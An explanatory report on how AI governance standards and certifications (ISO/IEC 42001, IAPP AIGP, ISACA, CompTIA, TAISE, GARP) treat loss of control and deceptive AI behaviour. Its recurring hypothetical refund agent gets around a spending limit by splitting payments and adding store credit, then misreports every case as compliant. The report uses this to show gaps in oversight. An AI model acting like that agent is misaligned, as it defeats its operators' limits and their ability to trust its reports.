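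Summaries can make the annex look more specific than it is. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, links the entry on automation to "the importance of maintaining human oversight", but the entry doesn't mention oversight. A practitioner who knows only the summary may think the standard prompts them to consider oversight more directly than it does.

### A retailer's refund agent

A hypothetical online clothes shop has bought an AI agent from a supplier. The agent reads customers' messages, issues refunds of up to $200 and changes customer accounts, for example by correcting an address or adding store credit.

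The shop's team starts by writing down the agent's purpose, which is to settle routine complaints. The objectives are to settle them within an hour, treat customers fairly and keep accounts secure. The team decides that it can accept small overpayments, but not account changes the customer didn't ask for.

In the impact assessment, the team considers a customer who needs the money from a wrongly refused refund, and another whose parcel goes to the wrong address. For foreseeable misuse, it describes a fraudster who pretends to be a customer. It then goes through the risk sources in Annex C:

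| Risk source | What the team might record |
|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | The agent miscalculates refunds on orders with gift cards or several deliveries |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | A customer cannot find out why the agent refused a refund |
| Level of automation | The agent repeats a mistake across hundreds of orders before staff notice |
| Machine learning | The agent learned from biased decisions and refuses some groups more often |
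| System hardware | A server fails midway through a payment and the customer receives it twice |
| System life cycle | An old agent still has access to accounts after the shop replaces it |
| Technology readiness | Staff stop checking refunds because the agent has worked well for months |

This is a decent register, and the annex was useful. Without the annex, the team might well have forgotten the old agent's access or its own complacency.

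To treat the risks, the team keeps the $200 limit, refers larger refunds to a person and checks a sample of the agent's daily summaries each week. When it compares these controls with Annex A, it sees that it should also keep event logs and give customers a way to complain. In the statement of applicability, it excludes the control on preparing data and explains that the supplier trained the model and the shop prepares no data for it.

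Now suppose managers cut the limit to $50 after a run of mistaken refunds. The agent's instructions are still to settle complaints, so it starts splitting larger refunds into several payments of $50. When staff block repeat payments, it adds store credit to customers' accounts instead. Its daily summary lists every case as settled within the limit.

The agent has evaded correction and misreported its actions, and the register describes neither. The team wrote the closest row, on automation, with honest mistakes in mind. The weekly check in that row relies on the agent's own summaries, so it would find nothing wrong. The logs may not reveal the problem either, because Annex B suggests recording outputs that fall outside a system's intended range, and each $50 payment is within that range.

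The process would have handled this behaviour well if someone on the team had already thought of it. She could have written a row saying that the agent might work around a limit and report that it had complied. The shop could then enforce the limit in its payment system, count refunds and store credit together for each order, and compare the summaries with the bank's records. These would count as controls beyond Annex A, listed in the statement of applicability and assigned an owner. But an auditor could certify the shop without that row, because no clause requires it.

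The shop might also discover the problem afterwards, for example if the accounts department notices that refunds exceed what the summaries report, or if an employee raises a concern. Clause 10.2 would then require the shop to correct the problem, consider its causes and check whether something similar could happen elsewhere. The standard therefore makes an organisation learn from incidents, but only after it has detected them.

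Blaming the shop's team entirely would be unfair, because the standard does not mention AI agents. In the guidance on measuring a system in operation, the example tasks are classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction, all ways of sorting data or making predictions from it. These examples suit a model that scores loan applications much better than one that can move money.

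### What the companion standards add

Annex C refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), for more detail. That document adapts ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, to AI. It has sections on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and an annex that matches these activities to the stages of a system's life. Like NIST's framework, it is guidance rather than a set of requirements.

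However, ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a blog post about the guidance, lists the same eleven objectives and seven risk sources as Annex C, so a practitioner who buys the guidance in search of more risks will mostly find the same headings. ANSI introduces the lists with a warning that people cannot fully "understand, predict, or control" increasingly complex AI systems, but neither list has an entry for that loss of control.

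ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on when and how to carry out impact assessments and what to record. It would help the shop's team trace what happens to customers when the agent goes wrong, but the team would still need some idea of how it might go wrong.

ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies. These cover auditors' competence, audit time and certification documents, according to an online guide called *ISO/IEC 42001*. A competent auditor with enough time may well ask harder questions about an agent that can make payments, but the shop's obligations remain those in ISO/IEC 42001.

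Among the companion documents, ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, addresses loss of control most directly. Its published scope includes whether people can observe a system's state, how control passes from the system to a person or another system, what resources that transfer takes, and how to test that it works. For the shop, this could mean checking that a supervisor can take over a case halfway through and see which payments the agent has already made.

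TS 8200 therefore fills part of the gap. It treats control as something engineers have to design and test, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 mentions the word only once. But the scope of TS 8200 doesn't mention deception, and a system's state is harder to observe when the system gives a false account of it. An organisation can also earn ISO/IEC 42001 certification without reading TS 8200, which came out later and isn't among the standard's references.

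### What a frontier developer's certificate covers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, hold this certificate too. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, among the certified companies. According to CEPA, the certificate confirms that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but it does not guarantee accurate answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT or prevent people from misusing Anthropic's Claude.

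Each organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers, so two certificates to the same standard can cover very different things. IBM holds one for the management system behind its Granite language models. Microsoft has regular audits for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Salesforce is certified for Agentforce, its product for building AI agents, and for two other AI products. If the clothes shop bought its refund agent from a certified supplier, an auditor would have examined how the supplier manages AI, but not the shop's own refund limits or weekly checks.

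Public information can make it hard to tell what an auditor examined. CEPA counts OpenAI as certified, but *Product compliance status* (2026), OpenAI's table of its audited products, has columns for security and privacy standards and none for ISO/IEC 42001. Both could be right, since the table may omit some certificates. A customer would have to ask whether the certificate covered a particular OpenAI product.

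Anthropic is a useful case because it has published a good deal about its other safety work. In January 2025, it announced that the certification body Schellman had certified its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). The company said this independently confirmed that it had a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The announcement describes testing and monitoring to check that systems behave as intended, along with policies, transparency measures and assigned responsibilities.

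In the same announcement, Anthropic says the certification builds on its existing Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous its capabilities are. Anthropic also lists external certifications separately from its pre-release testing and its research on emergent risks, such as AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. In December 2025, the company published a plan for complying with SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

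Anthropic assesses dangerous capabilities and loss of control, but its certificate is weak evidence of that, because another developer could meet the same standard with a risk register full of privacy and fairness risks. Anthropic may well have included its work on severe risks in the certified management system, since the standard allows it. The statement of applicability would be the natural place to check.

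The public entries are less informative. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and sends users of its consumer products to a different page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms an entry for ISO/IEC 42001 but doesn't give its scope or the controls Anthropic chose. The standard requires a company to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so Anthropic has considerable freedom to decide who sees them.

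## What does the AI governance exam from the IAPP test?

The exam for the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential mostly tests whether candidates can run an AI governance programme and know which laws apply to it. If the IAPP spreads its questions evenly, only one or two of the 85 that count towards the score are about types of risk. The 2025 syllabus does not name loss of control, deceptive model behaviour or dangerous capabilities. One of its examples of risk, "misalignment with objectives", could include some of these, depending on what the IAPP means by it.

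Under ISO/IEC 42001, the clothes shop's team had to identify its refund agent's risks itself. Someone on such a team may well hold the AIGP, so what that person studied for it affects which risks go into the register.

### How the syllabus has changed

The IAPP released the first version of the AIGP body of knowledge in June 2023. Two later versions show where its priorities have moved:

| | Version 1.0.0 | Version 2.0.1 | Version 2.1 |
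|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Released June 2023 | In effect from 3 February 2025 | In effect from 2 February 2026 |
| Domains | Seven | Four | Four |
| AI-specific laws | The EU AI Act, then a draft, and other emerging rules | The EU AI Act | The EU AI Act and other AI laws that have passed |
| Wording relevant to advanced AI | "Acceleration risks", the Asilomar AI Principles and a domain on open debates | "Misalignment with objectives" and "autonomy" | Adds "agentic architectures" |

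(The IAPP's news article on the 2023 release counted "six main parts", but its later documents refer to seven domains.)

Version 2 made the biggest cuts. According to the IAPP's summary of the changes, it removed the history of AI, content the IAPP considered too technical, laws and frameworks that nobody had yet adopted, and all of Domain VII, "Contemplating ongoing issues and concerns". The introduction to the IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025) says the new version focuses on "practical responsibilities, not theoretical questions".

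There are sensible reasons to leave debates about the future of AI out of the exam. Candidates may have only 30 hours to study, and most of them need knowledge they can use at work right away. Open debates are also hard to test. According to the candidate handbook from IAPP (2024), every AIGP question in 2024 was multiple choice with exactly one correct answer, and people who disagree about the future of AI would also disagree about which answer was correct. The exam could still have tested whether candidates knew what the debate was about.

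The drawback is that a theoretical question can become a practical one before the next revision. By 2026, three US agencies had published advice on control incidents, in which an AI agent, without being prompted, goes beyond the limits its operator set.

The loss of Domain VII does not show that the exam used to cover losing control of AI. The domain's title does not mention it, and many open issues in AI governance are unrelated to it, such as who should pay when an AI system injures someone. "Acceleration risks" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI development is moving faster than safety research, or that a company is adopting AI faster than its staff can check it.

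The IAPP's publicity still reflects parts of the old syllabus. On its exam page, updated for the February 2026 exam, the IAPP says the credential shows "knowledge of debated issues surrounding AI governance". Its *AI Governance Professional (AIGP) Online Training* lists the topic "Contemplate ongoing issues and concerns", which is almost exactly the name of the domain removed from the syllabus. This may just be old sales copy. But separate groups of experts wrote the training and the exam, so the course could still be teaching debates that the exam no longer covers.

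In 2023 the IAPP planned to review the syllabus every six months. It now does so every year and gives candidates at least 90 days' notice of new content. The last two revisions took effect in early February, so the IAPP would have had to announce any changes for February 2027 by early November 2026. It is unclear whether the IAPP has published a new version.

### What the Asilomar AI Principles say about advanced AI

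The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 short statements that came out of a conference in Asilomar, California. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Five of the principles concern research and thirteen concern ethics and values. The last five deal with "longer-term issues":

- **Capability caution:** experts do not agree on how capable AI could become, so people should avoid strong assumptions about its upper limits.
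- **Importance:** advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
- **Risks:** efforts to plan for and reduce risks should be in proportion to their expected impact, especially for catastrophic or existential risks.
- **Recursive self-improvement:** AI systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity need strict safety and control measures.
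- **Common good:** developers should create superintelligence only to serve ethical ideals that many people share, and everyone should benefit from it, not just one country or organisation.

Two of the ethics principles also concern loss of control. One is that designers should be able to assure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems match human values for as long as the systems operate. The other is that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems".

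The principle of judging risks by expected impact conflicts with NIST's approach in the Generative AI Profile. Under that principle, even a small chance of an enormous disaster may deserve a lot of work, but NIST left "speculative risks" out of its profile. A candidate who had read both would at least know that people disagree about this.

The principles have limits as exam material, though. Each is one sentence long and gives no method, so a compliance officer could agree with all 23 and still not know how to test an AI agent. They do not mention AI systems that deceive people. The only principle on weapons opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, so it does not cover a chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent.

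Version 2.0.1 lists the OECD's principles, the NIST framework, two ISO standards and a newly added NIST testing programme called ARIA. It does not name the Asilomar Principles. The IAPP says it chose frameworks that are globally accepted or that others build on. Dropping the Asilomar Principles was understandable, because they are a public letter that individuals sign and no auditor checks a company against them. But they gave candidates a quick introduction to risks that are not in the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

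Some of the principles also look less distant than they did in 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic warned of serious risks to society from recursive self-improvement and urged companies to consider slowing or pausing development.

### Which risks the syllabus names now

The syllabus covers types of risk in its first part, competency I.A, which is about what AI is and why it needs governance. One performance indicator requires candidates to identify the risks and harms that AI poses to individuals, groups, organisations and society, such as "misalignment with objectives, ethics and bias risk, and complexity and scalability". Because these are examples, the exam may include other risks.

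The IAPP uses Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental skills from remembering facts to creating new work, to show how hard its questions are. The verb "identify" belongs to the second-lowest level, understanding, so a candidate needs to recognise a type of risk when it appears in a question, but not to work out how to test for it.

Another indicator lists characteristics of AI that make governance necessary, including opacity, autonomy, and potential for harm or misuse. An instructor could use "autonomy" to introduce loss of control and "misuse" to introduce dangerous capabilities, but would follow the syllabus equally well by using the same words to discuss self-driving cars and students who cheat on essays.

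Searching the text for the missing risks can be misleading. The word "deceptive" occurs once in version 2.0.1, but it refers to companies misleading their customers, in an indicator on consumer protection laws against "unfair and deceptive acts or practices". "AI safety" also occurs once, in the indicator on NIST's ARIA programme, without specifying which safety problems candidates should know about.

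The syllabus also requires candidates to understand the documents examined in the previous sections, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework with its companion Playbook of suggested actions. The IAPP doesn't list the Generative AI Profile, which contains NIST's entries on weapons and cyberattacks, so a candidate could prepare thoroughly for the NIST questions without reading about either risk.

Version 2.1 is a little better because it includes "agentic architectures", which are ways of building AI systems that plan and act by themselves. A candidate who studies them should at least know that such systems can do more than answer questions. But the phrase names a type of technology, and candidates still have to find out what could go wrong with it.

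The IAPP also added the word "system" in many places where the syllabus had referred only to models. This small change is useful because an agent's danger depends heavily on what surrounds the model. The shop's refund agent could do harm because it had access to payments and customer accounts, and a review of the model alone might have missed that access.

### What does "misalignment with objectives" mean?

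Researchers who work on loss of control use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system's goals or behaviour differ from what people intended. In an office, the word could mean that a project doesn't suit the company's goals.

The refund agent could be misaligned in both senses. If the shop bought it to settle complaints within an hour and it takes a day, it is a poor fit with the shop's objectives. If it splits refunds into $50 payments to get around a limit, it is doing something its managers tried to prevent. It matters which sense a candidate has in mind, because the delay would show up in ordinary performance figures and the split payments might not.

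The IAPP's glossary is partly meant to capture concepts from the AIGP training and certification, according to IAPP's *101 AI governance key terms for 2025* (2025). But an early edition, IAPP's *Key Terms for AI Governance* (2023), has no entry for alignment or misalignment. The closest match is in its definition of AI governance, which helps ensure that AI "aligns with stakeholders' objectives". Stakeholders could be managers, customers or the public. Both an agent with unwanted aims and a chatbot that customers find useless would fail to meet this standard.

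By late 2026 the IAPP's list had grown to 99 terms, including agentic AI and autonomy, but it still had no entry for "alignment", "AI alignment" or "AI safety". When the IAPP added the terms on agents in 2025, it said that agents' autonomy "could lead to unanticipated risks", but not what those risks might be.

Other IAPP material also suggests that "objectives" means the organisation's plans. *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* (Casovan, Jones and Chaudhry, 2024) begins its outline of the AI life cycle with planning and documenting a system's "concept and objectives". It sorts AI risks into four groups. The first is harm to individuals and society, and the other three are mostly problems for the company itself, namely legal trouble, financial loss and damage to reputation.

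However, the IAPP knows the other meaning of alignment. *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024*, which the IAPP produced with the consultancy FTI Consulting, has a chapter on AI safety that describes value alignment as one of the field's themes. The chapter says the field may also include preventing "so-called existential risks" from artificial general intelligence, and it mentions "rogue behavior", a category from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. In September 2024, four months before it approved version 2.0.1 of the syllabus, the IAPP published a one-page infographic about the report, listing alignment and rogue behaviour among the safety risks.

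The report offers little practical guidance on these risks. Its examples of safety practice include OpenAI's channel for user complaints and Microsoft's blocking of abusive prompts, which mainly address harmful output and misuse. They would not be much help to a company whose agent had bypassed its spending limit.

The phrase more likely means a poor fit with an organisation's objectives, because that is closer to the IAPP's own definition of AI governance. But it is broad enough for an exam question about an agent with unwanted aims, and a candidate who had read the safety chapter might well expect one. A glossary entry or the official AIGP textbook, *AI Governance: From Strategy to Execution*, could settle which meaning is intended. The IAPP celebrated the textbook's release at its Seattle conference in October 2026, according to IAPP's *The Book Launch Break*.

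### How many questions are about types of risk?

The exam has 100 questions, of which 85 are scored, according to both the exam page and the candidate handbook. The 2025 blueprint is consistent with that. It gives a range of questions for each of its four domains, and the midpoints of those ranges add up to 85. The maximums add up to 93, so the ranges cannot describe all 100 questions.

| Part of the syllabus | Scored questions | Share of 85 |
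|---|---|---|
| What AI is and why it needs governance (I.A) | 4–6 | 5–7% |
| Types of risk and harm, if I.A's questions are spread evenly | 1–1.5 | 1–2% |
| Privacy law | 4–6 | 5–7% |
| Other existing laws, such as discrimination and product liability | 4–6 | 5–7% |
| The EU AI Act | 5–7 | 6–8% |
| All three parts on law together | 13–19 | 15–22% |
| Standards and tools | 4–6 | 5–7% |
| Governing development | 21–25 | 25–29% |
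| Governing deployment and use | 21–25 | 25–29% |

Competency I.A has four performance indicators, and only one of them names types of risk. The blueprint doesn't show how the IAPP divides the questions among the four, so one or two questions on types of risk is an estimate, and there could be none. If each question were equally likely to fall under any of the four indicators, an exam with five questions on I.A would have none on types of risk about 24% of the time.

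Misalignment also shares its indicator with bias, complexity and any other risks the question writers choose. On the same assumptions, most candidates would not see a question about misalignment.

At the midpoints of these ranges, law gets about thirteen times as many questions as types of risk. A candidate who divided 30 hours of study in the same proportions would spend over five and a half hours on law and under half an hour on types of risk. Two further indicators, in the domains on development and deployment, require candidates to identify the laws that apply to a model.

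The emphasis on law is easy to defend. Companies can be penalized for breaking the EU AI Act, and their AI governance staff are supposed to warn them before that happens. Legal rules are also easier to test with multiple-choice questions than uncertain risks are.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the IAPP, because risk comes up throughout the domains on development and deployment, which account for about half the scored questions. Candidates have to know how to manage risks during training and testing, evaluate the terms of vendor agreements and document incidents. They also learn about red teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to make it misbehave. In 2024, about 30% of the questions were connected to realistic case studies, in which a candidate might have to spot a risk.

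Still, most of these indicators describe how to handle risks without naming them. An AIGP holder who suspects that an agent is misreporting its work should know how to document the problem, rate its severity and bring in the right colleagues, but whether she suspects it at all depends on what else she has learned.

In one sample question from the IAPP's 2026 study guide, candidates pick three of five metrics for monitoring a model that is already in use. The options include data drift (a change in the data a model receives), data quality, and latency (how long the model takes to respond). These are worth tracking, but the refund agent could do well on all of them while getting around the shop's limit. One sample question is weak evidence about a whole exam, but it gives an idea of what ordinary monitoring looks like to a candidate.

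### The indirect route through general-purpose models

The competency on AI laws requires candidates to understand the "distinct requirements for general purpose AI models". These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform many tasks. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers whose models pose "systemic risk", and candidates could come across loss of control and dangerous capabilities when studying these duties.

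According to the IAPP's 2024 report, systemic risk comes from highly capable models that could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

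Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes loss of control among the systemic risks. But a candidate can learn the threshold and the list of duties without opening the code, and those are the parts that suit exam questions. The competency has five to seven questions for five indicators, so general-purpose models would get about one question.

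The duties also fall on the model's provider. A hospital or clothes shop that uses the model is usually a deployer, so its compliance officer could reasonably decide that systemic risk is the provider's responsibility. She would be right about those legal duties, but the shop would still have to pay the refunds.

Version 2.1 added AI laws beyond the EU's, which may give candidates another way to learn about risks such as loss of control. In 2025 the IAPP left out US state laws because they were "piecemeal" and could overwhelm the rest of the exam. If version 2.1 includes California's SB 53, candidates may learn about frontier developers' safety plans, and Anthropic's plan covers loss of control.

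Another indicator, on forecasting and reducing the risks of "secondary or unintended uses and downstream harms", could cover dangerous capabilities. A candidate could apply it to a customer service chatbot that gives someone instructions for making a poison. The syllabus has no examples for this indicator, so someone from a privacy background may think first of a company reusing customer data for a new purpose.

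### The indirect route through switching a system off

The last indicator in version 2.0.1 is the most useful for loss of control. Candidates must know how to create a policy and controls to "deactivate or localize an AI model as necessary". This is more direct than ISO/IEC 42001, which doesn't require an organisation to show that it can shut a system down. The IAPP also added "fail-safe plans" to its glossary in 2025.

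An AIGP holder at the clothes shop could use this to write a policy covering who can switch off the refund agent, how to revoke its access to payments and customer accounts, and who answers complaints while it is off. The policy would help whether the agent had a software bug or was evading its limits.

The difficulty is knowing when to deactivate a model. The syllabus gives two example reasons, "regulatory requirements or performance issues". No regulator has complained about the refund agent, and its daily summaries show every case settled within the limit. If the shop judges performance by those summaries, nobody will see a reason to switch the agent off.

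Neither example prompts candidates to consider whether the agent might keep working after staff tell it to stop. Someone who had learned about loss of control would have the payment provider block the agent's access rather than rely on the agent to stop when told, then check the bank's records to make sure the refunds had stopped.

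## What do audit, risk and security credentials test?

Audit, risk and security credentials mainly test whether candidates can protect AI systems, audit how an organisation manages them and add AI to an existing risk programme. Their published outlines contain little about AI systems that act against their users' intentions. The main exception is a security exam from CompTIA, a company that certifies IT workers. The exam's topics include "excessive agency" and "autonomous systems", and candidates must know how to use a public catalogue of AI risks that includes loss of control and dangerous capabilities.

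The AIGP is popular with privacy and compliance staff, but auditors and security managers may well learn about AI risk from an audit, risk or security credential instead.

### ISACA's three exams

ISACA has separate AI credentials for three jobs. Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is for auditors, Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is for security managers, and Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR), launched in April 2026, is for people who manage IT risk. Each exam has 90 questions. ISACA publishes the percentage for each domain, which gives these approximate numbers of questions:

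| Exam | Domain | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA | AI governance and risk | 33% | 30 |
| AAIA | AI operations | 46% | 41 |
| AAIA | AI auditing tools and techniques | 21% | 19 |
| AAISM | AI governance and programme management | 31% | 28 |
| AAISM | AI risk management | 31% | 28 |
| AAISM | AI technologies and controls | 38% | 34 |
| AAIR | AI risk governance and framework integration | 37% | 33 |
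| AAIR | AI life cycle risk management | 21% | 19 |
| AAIR | AI risk programme management | 42% | 38 |

These exams are for people who already have a profession. AAIR candidates need experience in IT risk or advisory work and one of 25 other certifications, according to ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*. ISACA designed AAISM for holders of two established security certifications, and at launch AAIA was open to certified IT auditors, internal auditors and accountants. Candidates therefore already have firm habits for recognizing risks, and the exams extend those habits to AI.

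The outlines name few particular risks, partly by design. ISACA says in its AAISM FAQ that its exams focus on "core knowledge that will remain relevant for the foreseeable future". This approach has some merit, because a syllabus full of specific AI failures would date quickly, as NIST's Generative AI Profile did. But candidates have to get their examples elsewhere, most likely from ISACA's review manuals, which cost non-members $105 each and may name risks that the outlines don't.

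### What the AI Risk outline names

Of the three exams, AAIR comes closest to having a list of AI risks. ISACA's outline, *What is covered on the AAIR exam?*, has 23 tasks, and several name risks or sources of risk, including drift, bias, privacy, safety, intellectual property, suppliers and the environment.

One task is to "identify and classify risks associated with AI", but ISACA doesn't say what the classes are. Its examples for identifying risk scenarios are "threats, vulnerabilities, and attacks". These are security terms, and although a threat in security can be an accident, people more often think of an intruder. A candidate who works from those three words will probably write scenarios in which somebody does something to the AI system.

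Another task is to monitor "the risk landscape for emerging AI risk". Under this task, a candidate who had read about loss of control, deceptive model behaviour and dangerous capabilities could reasonably add them to her employer's risk register. However, ISACA gives no example of an emerging risk, so the task, like NIST's advice on unanticipated risks, mostly helps people who already know where to look.

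The outline is stronger on human oversight. Candidates must be able to assess "human oversight controls at critical decision points", whereas none of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 is about oversight. At the clothes shop, one such control is the rule that a person handles any refund above the agent's limit. An assessor could confirm that staff review every refund above the limit and still miss that the agent had been splitting large refunds into smaller ones that fell below it. To find the problem, she would have to ask whether the agent could avoid human review. An AAIR holder might ask that, but nothing in the outline prompts her to.

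AAIR also covers business continuity, which means keeping an organisation running when something fails. Its connection to loss of control is underrated. A shop that can't process refunds without its agent will be slow to switch the agent off, even when staff are suspicious. If the shop has rehearsed handling refunds by hand, the decision to switch it off is much easier.

ISACA Belgium's training presentation *ISACA Certification Updates* (2026) gives four groups of risk as the reasons for taking AAIR: governance and operational, security and data, legal and ethical, and strategic and financial. These are all risks to an enterprise. An agent that hides its work could fall under "operational", alongside server failures and staff mistakes, but the heading is unlikely to make practitioners think of it.

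### The audit and security management exams

In the audit exam, AI is mostly a process to examine. Of the 23 tasks listed in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 21 begin with "evaluate", and the auditor usually evaluates a programme, a policy or a control. For example, she might check whether the organisation has decided who owns AI risks, or how it manages changes to its AI systems.

Two parts of the outline come closer to covering the system's own behaviour. The largest domain includes supervising AI systems' "outputs, impacts, and decisions", and one task involves checking that AI systems are "aligned to business objectives, policies, and procedures".

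The AIGP syllabus left it unclear what "misalignment with objectives" meant. ISACA's wording is much clearer and refers to alignment in the business sense. The refund agent would still fail ISACA's test, because splitting refunds to get around a limit breaks the shop's policy. A test of business alignment can catch some of what researchers mean by misalignment, but only if the company has a rule against the behaviour. An agent that found a harmful shortcut nobody had thought to prohibit could still pass.

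The audit outline also requires candidates to know how to use AI to plan, carry out and report an audit, and how to evaluate the risks of doing so. The task on evaluating risks is a good place to teach auditors about deceptive behaviour by AI systems, since an auditor who has an AI system summarise the evidence needs to know whether the summary is true. AAIR candidates also learn to use AI for risk reporting and analysis, but their outline has no task on the risks of relying on it.

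AAISM treats AI mainly as something to protect. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* lists security architecture, vulnerability testing, suppliers and incident handling from containment to recovery. ISACA Belgium's slides for the credential open with recent breaches at Slack, Salesforce and Microsoft, in which attackers could get AI products to leak private data. The Salesforce product was Agentforce, for which the company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

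The exception in AAISM is a task on human oversight of "AI inputs/outputs including trust and safety, quality, explainability, and robustness". It gives security managers a reason to look at what a system does even when nobody has attacked it. But what they notice depends on what they count as an output. A manager would see nothing wrong in the refund agent's daily summaries but might find a problem by also checking its payments.

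None of ISACA's three outlines contains the word "agent". Trainers can still cover the topic. ISACA Belgium's slides include an article on agent risks, but it is about agents that attackers have manipulated.

### CompTIA's security exam

CompTIA launched SecAI+, an exam of at most 60 questions in 60 minutes, on 17 February 2026. The exam objectives (CompTIA, 2025) give 40 per cent of the exam to securing AI systems, 24 per cent to using AI for security work, 19 per cent to governance, risk and compliance, and 17 per cent to basic concepts. The exam therefore covers AI mainly as something to protect and secondarily as a tool. Candidates learn about encryption, access controls, and attacks such as data poisoning and model theft.

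CompTIA's objectives are also far more specific than ISACA's, and they include several topics that bear on the missing risks.

"Excessive agency" means that an AI system has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. The term appears near the end of a list of 21 items under "attacks", next to "overreliance". The countermeasures in the objectives include least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs. At the clothes shop, this would have denied the refund agent permission to add store credit, leaving it one fewer way around its limit, whatever its reason for trying to get around it.

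The heading is less helpful. Candidates have to "analyze the evidence of an attack", so they may learn to look for someone who tricked the system into misusing its permissions, but nobody tricked the refund agent.

CompTIA expects candidates to be able to explain six risks: bias, data leaks, damage to reputation, poor accuracy, problems with intellectual property and "autonomous systems". It doesn't specify what is risky about autonomy, so an instructor could cover that topic by discussing only delivery robots.

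The most promising item is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which candidates must be able to use when modelling threats. It is a public catalogue of risks that researchers collected from many other frameworks. Its categories include dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. No other syllabus compared here includes a source that covers both so directly.

The repository is only one of five threat-modelling resources under one of six objectives on securing AI systems. If CompTIA spread its questions evenly, a full exam would have about four questions on all five resources together, and fewer than one on the repository. The other four resources mainly cover attacks and security flaws, which will be more familiar to a security analyst with a few years' experience.

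SecAI+ also covers one dangerous capability, assisting cyberattacks, in some depth. Candidates must explain how AI helps attackers with reconnaissance, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), malware and automated attacks. The objectives do not include help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which is reasonable for a cybersecurity exam but means candidates learn about only some dangerous capabilities.

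Deceptive model behaviour has no entry, but some of the controls would help with it. Candidates learn to monitor and protect logs, which staff can use to check an agent's reports. The monitoring list also includes "response confidence level", which is much weaker evidence when the model itself supplies the figure.

### Does "AI safety" include alignment?

The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry group whose registry lists Anthropic's certificate, offers the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) credential, with a course it developed with Northeastern University. AI safety researchers would expect a course with that name to cover alignment with people's intentions, not just with business objectives.

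The Alliance's public descriptions of the course don't mention alignment in that sense. Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* lists ten modules, on subjects such as ethics, compliance, cloud security and data privacy. The Alliance's *TAISE Curriculum Overview* (2025) gives bias and explainability as examples of key challenges. The launch announcement, Theimer's *Introducing TAISE* (2025), calls the course "an AI security training and certificate program". In these descriptions, "safety" seems to mean security and responsible use.

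Alignment is most likely to come up in module 7, "Introduction to AI Security and Safety". The module explains the difference between security and safety, according to *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certification*, a course page from the training company Learning Tree. To explain that difference well, an instructor would almost have to mention that an AI system can cause harm when nobody has attacked it, and could easily go on to discuss systems that pursue the wrong goal. But Learning Tree's summary of the module moves on to "the unique challenges of securing GenAI", which is a security topic.

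Even if module 7 covers alignment, candidates don't need to learn it to pass. The exam has six questions on each module and a pass mark of 80 per cent, so a candidate could get all six questions on module 7 wrong, plus six others, and still pass. The exam is also open-book and unsupervised.

AI agents appear in module 3, on uses of AI. Learning Tree's summary of that module mentions deepfakes, misinformation and bias, which all come from a system's output. It doesn't mention harm from an agent's actions, such as making payments or deleting files.

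The certificate's name could mislead employers. A company that hires a "Trusted AI Safety Expert" to oversee its agents could easily assume that the person has studied how agents evade human control, but the certificate alone is not good evidence of that.

### GARP and financial risk

The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) mainly certifies people who manage risk at banks and investment firms. Its Risk and AI (RAI) exam has 80 multiple-choice questions, and GARP expects candidates to study for 100 to 130 hours. That is at least three times the minimum the IAPP recommends for the AIGP, so GARP has more room to cover unfamiliar subjects.

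GARP's *RAI Certificate* describes a curriculum on the history of AI, its tools and techniques, "AI risks and risk factors", responsible and ethical AI, and the governance of data and models. The optional case studies involve credit scoring, lending decisions, and predicting investment returns, loan defaults and the economy.

In all of these cases, the firm loses money or treats a customer unfairly if a model makes a bad prediction. Banks have long managed this kind of problem well, under the name "model risk". They test a model on data that wasn't used to train it, track its errors over time and have separate staff review it. But a credit-scoring model doesn't send payments or write reports about its own conduct, so the case studies give candidates little practice with systems that do.

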